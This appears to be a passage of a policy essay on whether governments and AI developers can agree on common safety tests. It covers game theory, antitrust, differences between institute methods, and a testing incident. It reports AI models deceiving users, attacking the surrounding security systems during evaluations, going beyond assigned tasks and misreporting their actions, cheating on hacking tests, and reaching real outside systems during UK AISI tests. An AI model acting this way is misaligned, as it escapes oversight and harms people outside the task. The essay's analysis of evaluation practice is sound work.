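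The remaining layer, what a result triggers, is harder to divide. Suppose a model passes the official test, but an independent evaluator finds that it deceives its users. If only the official test counts, the finding may bring only bad publicity. Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI capabilities* makes the general point that even a trustworthy warning matters only if someone has to act on it. But if any accredited evaluator could stop a launch, one overcautious or mistaken evaluator could delay a useful product, and developers would lose the certainty they asked for. A law could instead require the official tester to investigate a serious independent finding within a fixed time and publish its decision. Evaluators could then keep inventing new tests without each having a veto, though the official tester would need enough staff to respond.

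## Whether developers really wait, and what they gain or lose by it

Writing even a minimal common test takes scarce experts, a lot of computing power and many months, and once the test exists every competitor can use it. A developer might therefore prefer to let a government write it, in which case developers' public requests for a standard would partly be a way to shift that burden to the government. But waiting has disadvantages too, and companies don't always act on the incentives outsiders think they have.

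### The volunteer's dilemma

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this kind of problem in 1985 and called it the volunteer's dilemma. Everyone in a group would benefit if one member did a burdensome job, and each hopes that another will do it. To use invented numbers, four developers might each gain 8 from a common test, which any one of them could write but would lose 5 by writing. A developer that writes the test ends up with 3, while one that lets another write it gets 8. If nobody writes it, they all get nothing.

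Identical firms that cannot coordinate have no obvious way to pick a volunteer. The usual solution is a symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which every firm abstains with the same probability, *q*, and none could do better by changing its behaviour alone. A firm that writes the test gets 3. A firm that abstains gets 8 unless the other three also abstain, which happens with probability *q*³, so its expected payoff is 8(1 − *q*³). The two choices are equally good when *q*³ = 5/8, which makes *q* about 0.85. All four firms then abstain, leaving the test unwritten, about 53% of the time. With only two firms, *q* is 5/8 and the test goes unwritten 39% of the time. The risk is higher in a larger group because each firm has more others who might write the test instead.

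By contrast, a government that cares about the total gain should write the test every time, because the four firms together gain 32 from a test that costs 5, even before counting the public's gain in safety.

The government has to keep its promise, however. Suppose the firms believe there is a one in four chance that the government will write the test, and they must decide whether to write it themselves before finding out. Abstaining then looks safer, so each firm abstains about 94% of the time, and the chance that nobody writes the test, including the government, rises from 53% to 59%. If the firms think the government's chance of writing it is three in eight or higher, they stop writing altogether. On these numbers, the promise does more good than harm only if the government is at least 47% likely to keep it. The governments at Bletchley promised shared standards "in due course", and that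 promise may have been vague enough to do harm if any developer was counting on it.

Two of the model's assumptions fit AI developers poorly. The first is that firms can't share the cost. Four firms that split it equally would pay 1.25 each and keep 6.75, though any of them could still refuse to pay its share. The second is that they all want the same test. In practice a company would rather have rules built around methods it already uses, so the company that writes a test may gain more from it than the others do. Firms with different preferences are likely to produce several rival drafts instead of none, which is closer to what happened. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had published their own policies for managing catastrophic risks.

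### Methods that go out of date

A developer that settles its methods early may soon have to discard them. In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the dangerous abilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards. Its instructions for testers included using 1% of computing power for elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer before a danger threshold. Thirteen months later, the company dropped both. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), specific methods can become outdated as research advances, and the science could not support a precise buffer. Anthropic also lengthened one of the intervals that trigger a full assessment from three months to six, because the shorter one had pushed its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

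Slower studies can produce results that are already out of date. Anthropic (2026) supported a large laboratory trial to find out how much its models help with dangerous biology, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

These losses give a company some reason to let others go first. They give it less reason to wait for a government, because the government's methods would become outdated just as fast, though the company would at least not have paid for them.

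An official test may also persuade people whom a company's own test would not. In August 2026, PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* suggested that banks and other regulated businesses might treat the administration's voluntary tests of hacking ability as something like "a seal of inspection". The order behind the tests disclaimed any licensing system, but a developer without the seal might still lose customers. In American negligence cases, following a government safety standard generally counts in a company's favour, though it is seldom conclusive, and the other side can more easily attack a test that the company designed for itself.

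### What antitrust law allows

Competitors who write rules together must also consider antitrust law. The Sherman Act, the main American statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some outright, including agreements to fix prices, divide a market or restrict output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks that joint testing and the sharing of incident reports would probably survive that weighing, provided companies kept commercial secrets such as prices and release dates out of it. An agreement to hold back dangerous models is riskier, because a court could see it as a restriction on output. Felstead examines four versions of a scheme, devised by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which one model's failure in a test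 leads other developers to pause similar work:

- If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If developers sign a contract to pause together, the risk is considerable, and a court might condemn the contract without weighing its benefits.
- If each developer makes a separate agreement with the same auditor, and promises to pause when the auditor reports a failure at another company, the effect may still be a joint restriction on output. Independent auditing and objective tests would help the developers defend it.
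- If a law requires the pause, obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

Developers can probably agree on which risks to test, how to test them and how to report the results without breaking antitrust law. The legal risk arises in the fourth layer of a common test, what a result triggers, if they agree that they will all stop. They therefore have a good legal reason to want government rules for that layer, but antitrust law is a weak reason to leave the other three unwritten.

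American law gives some protection to joint research and to bodies that develop standards. A 1993 act requires courts to judge them under the rule of reason and lets participants limit any damages to the actual loss, rather than the triple damages normally available in antitrust cases. The act's protection for joint ventures does not cover restrictions on output, and Felstead proposes a narrow exception for safety pauses. He doubts that genuine cooperation on safety would break existing law, but thinks the uncertainty alone may deter companies. Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on what they permit. Aidan Gomez's complaint that the leading developers were forming a "cartel" shows how a rival might describe even well-meant cooperation.

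### What waiting costs

A bank that adopts a model this year has to satisfy its supervisors this year, and an insurer has to price the risk before governments have agreed how to measure it. A developer's assurance that a standard is coming does little to help either of them. In August, customers could not yet know what the official seal would certify, because the administration had not released its metrics. Until they know, a developer with detailed results of its own can offer them evidence that a developer that has waited lacks.

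A developer that goes first can also influence the law. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers to publish frameworks of this kind. Anthropic has an interest in this account, but the order of events supports it. A company whose internal policy resembles a later law will find that law easier to follow. The influence was limited to the idea of having a framework, however, and Anthropic itself dropped some of its early test methods.

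The absence of a standard also does not protect a company that causes harm. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but the court thought a whole trade could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI developer that skipped an affordable test because no government had yet required it could face the same argument.

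### Finished models

The clearest way for a developer to wait would be to hold back a finished model until common rules exist. OpenAI held back two models in 2026, but both times it was following its own rules.

The first was GPT-6 Astra. In August OpenAI slowed its development because the model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown, and a White House official said OpenAI had told the administration about it voluntarily. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was at the Critical level. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding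 each step. By then OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and considered them sufficient to release the model with tighter limits on its most advanced hacking abilities.

OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in to secure its training systems. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a major one on 28 August.

Four weeks after clearing Astra, OpenAI cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. It confirmed the decision on 28 September, after the Wall Street Journal broke the story. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI had set that bar itself, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety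 tests* (2026). The company had found high levels of deception and a tendency to go beyond the task without checking back for instructions. The model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its own actions, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

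OpenAI had reason to look careful, because the White House and the leading developers announced their voluntary accord the next day, but cancelling a product weeks before its launch is a lot to give up for appearances. The more serious reservation is that OpenAI both set the test and judged the result. Another developer with the same results could have set a more lenient standard and launched.

There is little sign of developers waiting in this first sense. OpenAI acted without a common standard in both cases of delay, and five developers gave American officials access to their models without one. Anthropic did withhold one model, Mythos 5.1, from UK AISI, but that case has more to do with whether one government's test can substitute for another's.

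### Test methods

The published frameworks look at first like evidence that developers are still leaving their test methods for a government to settle. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions, and companies tended to promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance.

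Low scores alone don't show that the companies were waiting for a government. The assessment covers what companies wrote in 2025, which may differ from what they did. The pattern of scores also suggests other causes. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54% overall. The gap was widest in governance, where the best practices would have scored 75% and the typical company scored 20%. Governance includes steps such as naming a risk officer and setting up an internal audit, which need no official test or new science, so companies that neglected it were probably not waiting for CAISI to show them how. In risk analysis, which depends on methods that researchers are still developing, even combining the best practices would have scored only 39%.

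Anthropic acknowledges in its current policy that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It attributes this to the speed of AI development. A government standard might eventually fill the gap, but the company does not say it has stopped work to wait for one, and it revised its definition of automated AI research twice between April and July 2026.

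OpenAI has also kept writing tests. When Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, the company worried that the model had already seen the test material, so it built a private version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. It also adapted the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned work. With its safeguards switched off, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI could have waited for the US government, which was finalising its own tests of hacking ability the same summer.

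Other documents from 2026 fit this pattern and suggest that OpenAI saw no conflict between asking for shared rules and drafting its own. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework that matches its practices to Californian and European rules, and said that some of its internal practices went further than the law required. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* later called for common measurements and incident reporting. A week after that, on the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines for the evidence a developer should assemble before continuing a major training run.

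### Working together without a government

Developers have also done some of this work jointly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum has analysed what the companies' frameworks have in common, and it runs a fund for independent safety research. In March 2025 it announced an agreement under which members share information, although Felstead found very few public details of how this works. Because rivals can split costs through the Forum, the volunteer's dilemma describes their situation less well. Felstead sees the Forum as useful for general principles, joint policy messages and some exchange of information, but looks to direct dealings between companies for binding commitments and closer technical work.

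In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal evaluations on the other's models and published the findings, without waiting for a government to write a standard. Each company used its own tests, so the exercise did not produce a common set. It also covered only models that were already public, so it could not have informed the decision to release them. Two companies with an interest in safety could arrange such an exchange whenever they liked, but neither could make a third company join or act on a bad result.

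OpenAI also agreed terms directly with the embedded assessors it names in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, without a government standard to work from.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Conditional promises, the third kind of waiting, are easier to find. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). It also promised to keep its own safeguards at a "more protective" level. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could let standards slip across the industry, since each company could point to the others.

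Anthropic went furthest. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that under its original policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced that policy with one that separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The second set of measures is more ambitious, and the policy states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

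Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND, for instance, considered protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would be ready to coordinate by the time its models became this capable. So its retreat was partly a response to government inaction, although the conditions it then wrote into the policy concern competitors.

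Those conditions apply to models that could replace the company's whole research staff at competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else in building such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such a case and it cannot yet match them. If just one competitor has adopted a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will try to match it but will not necessarily delay.

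The policy makes no firm promise to pause if a careless rival is close behind, when the pressure to launch would be greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the conditions do not cover. It defends the general approach by arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it relaxed the promise before competition forced it to.

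The old promise was less firm than many people supposed. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A conditional promise that a company will keep may also be better than an absolute one that it would abandon under pressure. Still, the February change made it harder for the public to criticise Anthropic. Anyone could have criticised it for breaking the old commitment to pause, but under the new one they would first have to establish what its competitors were doing.

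OpenAI has since made a similar argument about competition and proposed a way to address the problem. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for shared safety standards. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before taking AI past each of a series of agreed limits, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal leaves open what the first limit would be and how developers would pass the check. OpenAI argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground, and said that its own pause in training and evaluation had put it at a competitive disadvantage. It accepted that disadvantage for a few weeks, but it is much less certain that a company would do so for a year with a rival about to overtake it.

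The record therefore mostly shows the third kind of waiting, and developers are waiting for one another at least as much as for a government. Each company would be willing to take a costly precaution if it were confident that the others would too, unlike in the volunteer's dilemma, where one volunteer is enough. Two outcomes are therefore stable, one in which all the companies take the precaution and one in which none do. If none do, a legal requirement could move them all to take it without the antitrust risk of a private agreement.

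Even without legal force, a common test could give each company evidence about the others. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply. To meet its condition about competitors, it would need strong evidence on every rival building a comparable model, including any that publishes little. That judgement would be much easier if one trusted tester assessed them all using the same method. Results from several institutes would help only if their methods were similar enough for the results to be compared.

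## Whether the institutes can agree on how to test

In the autumn of 2024, the American, British and Singaporean safety institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics questions and got different scores. They were preparing for the first meeting of an international network of government testers, whose members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The three institutes wanted to learn how to test together, so they chose an openly released model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and three public question sets.

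*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that teams from Singapore, Britain and the United States first got scores of 89.9%, 94.8% and 96.4% for the same model. All three had shown the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. When they compared their code and the model's answers, they found that they had set different limits on answer length and that their software extracted the final number differently. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

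The institutes found a wider gap in reading comprehension, on a test set that includes questions that can't be answered from the passage. The American institute scored the model at 82.7, Singapore's at 77.5 and Britain's at 73.3. The gap came from differences in method rather than from a mistake. The American team spent longer on its instructions and had the model reason before answering, while the other two gave it only basic instructions. If a law had set a threshold of 80, the model would have crossed it only in the American test.

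Only the American institute ran the third set, which covers fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, so the test itself may have caused some of the difference.

Sharing code can help competent teams find bugs, but it cannot settle the reading comprehension result. The teams first have to decide whether to measure what the model does with ordinary instructions or what it can do with the best ones.

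### What else changes a score

The limit on computing can affect results even more than the instructions do. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and testers usually cap the number an agent may use on each task. In mid-2026 UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared results under different caps. It rated models by the length of the hacking tasks they could complete 80% of the time, measured in hours of work for a skilled person. The best models managed tasks of about two hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with a cap of 50 million.

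Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a low cap makes progress look slower than it is. But on a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, so requiring a huge budget for every test would waste money. UK AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model can still complete harder tasks with more tokens. For a common test, this approach may work better than a fixed number, because testers could agree on how to choose the budget and let the figure rise as models change.

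Testers also have to decide whether to leave a model's safeguards on. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the institutes switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models they compared it with, so that refusals would not hide what those models could do. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The comparison therefore shows which models are most capable, but not which would help a member of the public most, because the public versions of the American models have their safeguards on.

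Scoring causes disagreement too. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* records that in July 2026 the institute found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. If a model finds the answer online instead of breaking into the target, one tester might count the run as a success and another might discard it.

### Three successes in ten attempts

In April 2026 UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. The institute estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. On average it completed 22 steps.

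Whether a model passes a test depends on how many attempts it gets and how many must succeed, and nobody has written a rule for this. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent. A tester who allows one attempt will see it fail 70% of the time, while one who allows ten will see at least one success about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If the model must succeed in at least half of ten attempts, it passes only 15% of the time.

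By July, UK AISI and CAISI had results for weaker and stronger models on the same network. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, and the strongest model in seven. The table shows how often each model would pass under each rule if its true success rate matched these results.

| Rule for a pass | Kimi K3 (10% per attempt) | Mythos Preview in April (30%) | Strongest model (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
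| Succeeds in a single attempt | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Succeeds at least once in ten | 65% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| Succeeds at least five times in ten | 0.2% | 15% | 95% |

Under the "at least once" rule, all three models would usually pass, although one is seven times as reliable as another. That may be the right rule for an attacker who can keep trying without consequences, as in the simulated network, which has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a well-defended company, a failed attempt might alert the security team, so the chance of succeeding the first time would matter more.

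The institutes have treated one success as enough to show an ability. UK AISI concluded from Mythos Preview's three successes that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once it had initial access. The joint assessment reached almost the same conclusion about Kimi K3 from a single success. Relying on one success is defensible for a warning, but it would be a strict threshold for blocking a release.

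Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of the success rate. With three successes in ten, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. At 7%, ten attempts would produce at least one success only about half the time. UK AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, up from three. The difference could be chance, since two identical models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version's three successes in ten attempts on a second simulated network, which no model had solved before, are better evidence of improvement. Because both versions had the same name, a common test would also have to specify the exact version behind each result.

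Testers cannot set the number of attempts separately from the token budget. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt. A tester with only 100 million in total could run one full attempt or ten attempts of 10 million each. The ten short ones would almost certainly all fail, because no model the institute tested had completed the network with a budget below 30 million. Even within UK AISI's own comparison, Mythos Preview had ten attempts at the full budget, while several older models had only five.

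### Testing across languages

The network's second joint exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. According to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. The models held conversations, and human annotators and another AI model judged the answers. Afterwards, participants asked organisers to leave the AI judge's verdicts off the annotators' sheet so that the annotators would not simply follow them.

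The third exercise, in 2025, adopted that change and moved from conversations to agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands of work. In the strand led by Singapore, two models used simulated tools such as email to carry out 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were open requests for help with fraud. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file containing a hidden malicious instruction. The larger model behaved safely in about 46% of cases on average, and the smaller one in about 23%. In some categories of the earlier, conversational exercise, models had reached about 99%, though the models and tasks were different.

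The graders often disagreed about what counted as safe. One AI judge disagreed with the human annotators in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. When agents began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, humans failed them for starting, but some AI judges passed them because they hadn't finished. The humans also disagreed among themselves, for instance about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* describes a follow-up exercise designed to explore these problems with more realistic tasks.

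A high safety score can also reflect a lack of ability. The Canadian team found that the agents resisted malicious instructions hidden in harmless tasks better in Farsi than in English. The team attributed this to the agents being worse at following Farsi instructions and at using tools with Farsi text. It expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. A government that saw only the score might have concluded that the agents were safer in Farsi.

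### What happened when testers varied the settings

UK AISI led the other strand, on hacking. It ran the tests with Australia and the EU's AI Office, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The three bodies gave two openly released models 119 "capture the flag" tasks from two public sets and changed one setting at a time.

Most changes made little difference. Neither rewording the instructions nor removing one of the agent's tools had a significant effect. Raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's performance and left the other's almost unchanged. The choice of task set mattered most, since one set was much harder for both models. Seah and colleagues also found that going from five attempts to ten did little to reduce uncertainty about the average score. On individual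 tasks, however, a single attempt could easily be misleading. In the easier set, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 49% of tasks, and the other did so on 57%.

Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens brought almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues warned that more capable models might need more tokens, and by March 2026 UK AISI had evidence that modest limits understated what newer models could do. UK AISI explained that older models had usually stopped making progress early because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly raised the cost. If the network had made its 2025 result a fixed limit, it would have been out of date in less than a year.

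The United States does not appear on the published participant lists for the second and third exercises, although the hacking strand used software that CAISI had written.

### The principles agreed in San Diego

In December 2025, CAISI hosted the network's members in San Diego, where they discussed good practice with researchers and companies. By then the network had dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of agreement. Evaluators should:

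- decide what an evaluation is for before they run it;
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
- match the model's settings to the purpose of the test;
- check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts;
- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- state how uncertain the results are and design tests that reflect real use;
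- consider different languages and cultures.

The members have agreed to be open about their testing choices, but they can still choose differently. If the three institutes had each explained their methods in full in 2024, readers could have seen why their reading comprehension scores differed, but they still would not have known which score to use. The third principle lets an evaluator measure either the best a model can do or its performance in ordinary use, as long as the choice suits the purpose.

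The members also listed questions they could not yet answer. They had not settled whether every evaluation needs a "risk model", an account of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. They did not know which measurements to prioritize when money is short, or how to test a complete AI system instead of the model inside it. They also had not settled how flexible a report template should be, or which information evaluators should withhold because it could help someone misuse a model.

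CAISI described the outcome more cautiously, as a "preliminary consensus". NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) notes that the consensus reflects much of CAISI's own work, and says that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Partners who want neutral rules may find this uncomfortable. So far, though, the agreed principles do not seem particularly American. A Kenyan or French tester would have as much reason as an American one to state uncertainty or read transcripts.

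### From CAISI's draft to the network's guidance

Two weeks before the network published its principles, CAISI issued its own draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is voluntary and covers tests that software can run and score. Its three parts deal with choosing the objective and the test, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI took comments until 31 March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents its researchers' findings on how reliably AI agents perform, such as whether a model succeeds once or seven times in ten attempts.

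NIST has since added to this work. NIST's *New Report* introduces NIST AI 800-3, a companion publication on statistical models for analysing test results. NIST has also started a programme that tests models on questions they have not seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

The network, NAAIMES, finished its first guidance when members met in Seoul in July 2026. *Best Practice* (2026) builds on CAISI's draft, is written for third-party evaluators, and is more specific than the San Diego principles. For example, it recommends that evaluators divide a question set into three separate parts: two to five questions to get a feel for how the model behaves, typically 70% to 80% to refine their instructions and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. The percentages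 are a rule of thumb for the separation that UK AISI already keeps between practice tasks and scored ones.

The guidance also offers a partial answer to the reading comprehension problem. Under it, evaluators who compare models should mark all answers in the same way, but they need not always give every model identical instructions. Instructions that suit one model may suit another badly, and a low score would then be a poor measure of what the second model can do. Two institutes that followed this advice could still put different amounts of work into finding good instructions, but they would at least mark to the same standard.

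For most of the disputed settings, the guidance asks evaluators to record and justify their choices, including whether safeguards were on, how much reasoning they allowed the model, how many attempts they gave it and how they combined the results. It sets no standard number of attempts and no minimum budget.

Its scope is also narrow. It leaves out tests of agents, tests of safeguards, assessments by human experts, studies of how much a model helps a person (uplift), tests of how a model tends to behave, and how to interpret results. A tester could use it for a set of chemistry questions like DualChem, but not for "The Last Ones", which tests an agent. The easiest tests to standardise are therefore the furthest along, while assessing governments' most serious worries depends more on the others. CAISI's November 2026 draft on measuring uplift begins to fill one of these gaps, but so far only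 for the United States.

Members have also published separate papers on the questions left open in San Diego, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, but would withhold dangerous material such as chemical weapons questions and methods for breaking safeguards. Singapore's institute explains how to test a whole system in realistic conditions. France's institute recommends starting with quick, cheap tests and deciding in advance which results would change the next step. Each paper gives one institute's views, which the other members have not adopted as common rules. The network plans to write guidance on agents next.

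### What the European Code requires

The network's guidance is not binding. The EU's Code of Practice has more force because it is linked to the AI Act. According to NAAIMES, an appendix to the Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Internal validity means that the score reflects what the tester set out to measure, rather than a software bug or a leaked answer. External validity means that the result holds outside the test. "The Last Ones" has limited external validity for well-defended companies because its network has no defenders. A result is reproducible if another team following the same procedure gets much the same result.

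A regulator could use these terms to reject careless work. But two careful testers could meet all three requirements and still disagree about whether Mythos Preview had passed, if one allowed it a single attempt and the other allowed ten. The network's guidance might eventually make the terms more precise, since the EU's AI Office belongs to the network and has run tests with the other members.

### When tests reached the outside world

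After two years of discussing how to make tests accurate, the institutes learned in the summer of 2026 that they also needed better rules for running them safely. On 28 July, five days after UK AISI announced the network's guidance, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that agents taking a hacking test had acted against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. The institute shut the tests down within about an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm, and a person outside the institute had refused the most serious attempt. OpenAI and Anthropic also reported incidents that summer in which models under test reached outside systems.

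UK AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to see the most the models could do. Both choices were common practice. But nobody was monitoring the agents' actions in real time or had told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible within its intended limits. The institute admits that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

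The network's new guidance would not have filled the gap. It recommends cutting off the internet where a test doesn't need it, but to stop models from looking up answers. UK AISI has since decided that testers must justify internet access each time. It is also introducing live monitoring and checking that agents can solve each task in the intended way. It published an update on its more secure test environment on 1 October. These rules apply only to UK AISI, so a model that is safe to test under them could still cause trouble when another institute tests it under looser ones.

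Safety rules also affect the scores. UK AISI had allowed internet access partly so that agents could download the tools they needed. If one institute now restricts access and another does not, the same model may score higher at the second. In the incident, one agent also left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so their attempts were not independent. Without independence, a figure such as 97% can't be calculated from the success rate of a single attempt.

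### Which layer is nearest to agreement

The institutes are closest to agreement on which risks to test, one of the four layers of a common test. The clearest case is hacking, which British, American, European and Australian testers have all worked on, often using the same public tasks. Agreement on other risks is harder to judge. None of the three joint exercises covered biological or chemical weapons, although Britain and the United States both give them priority, and secrecy would make it difficult for all ten members to test for them together.

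The members have agreed on what a good test report should contain, but not on how closely to follow a template or what to keep secret. They share a procedure for running the simplest kind of test, and usually record their choices when running other kinds. CEPA described the parallel American, European, British and G7 efforts as "a cacophony rather than solutions". That is a fair description of governments' plans, but it is too harsh on the technical staff, who found the cause of their first disagreement within weeks.

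The Kimi K3 assessment shows that two willing institutes can agree on how to test a model. UK AISI and CAISI used the same simulated network, gave the model ten attempts at 100 million tokens each, and published one set of results, so neither government had to work out why the other's score was different. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. However, the way Moonshot's model was hosted restricted which tests the institutes could run, so they estimated its overall hacking ability from a single set of 41 tasks.

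The institutes have made almost no progress on deciding what should happen in response to a test result. Moonshot planned to let anyone download its model by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on 23 July. They reported that the model had taken over the simulated network in one of ten attempts, but did not say what anyone should do about it.

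## Whether a common test reduces duplicated work

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and produced one report when they might have produced two. Developers hope a common test would spare them repeated work in the same way, and OpenAI relied heavily on this argument in its letter to California. Whether a common test would do so depends on which work the testers would stop doing.

Institutes duplicate design work when each writes its own questions, builds its own simulated networks and pays its own experts to check the answers. They duplicate test runs when each tests the same model, which takes computing power, staff to fix software faults and people to read the transcripts. Developers also repeat work, because they have to give each tester access, often to a version of the model without safeguards, answer its questions and read its findings.

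Sharing a test design removes only the duplicated design work. To avoid repeated test runs and repeated requests to developers, governments also need to accept each other's results, an arrangement called mutual recognition.

### A worked example

Suppose that four institutes each want to test the same six models. Designing a test costs 10 units, running it on one model costs 2, and agreeing on a shared design costs 5 in total. (All these figures are invented.)

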